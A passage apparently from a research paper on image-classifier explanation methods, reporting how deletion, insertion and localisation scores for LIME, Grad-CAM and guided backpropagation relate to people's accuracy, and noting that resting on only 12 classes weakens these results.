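Within a single method, some scores did follow people's performance. For LIME and guided backpropagation, people's estimates were more accurate for classes with better deletion scores. For Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, they were more accurate for classes whose maps fell more within the object's box. But for LIME, they were less accurate for classes with better insertion scores. Each of these results rests on only 12 classes, and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes,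 so one or two unusual classes could produce a significant result in either direction.
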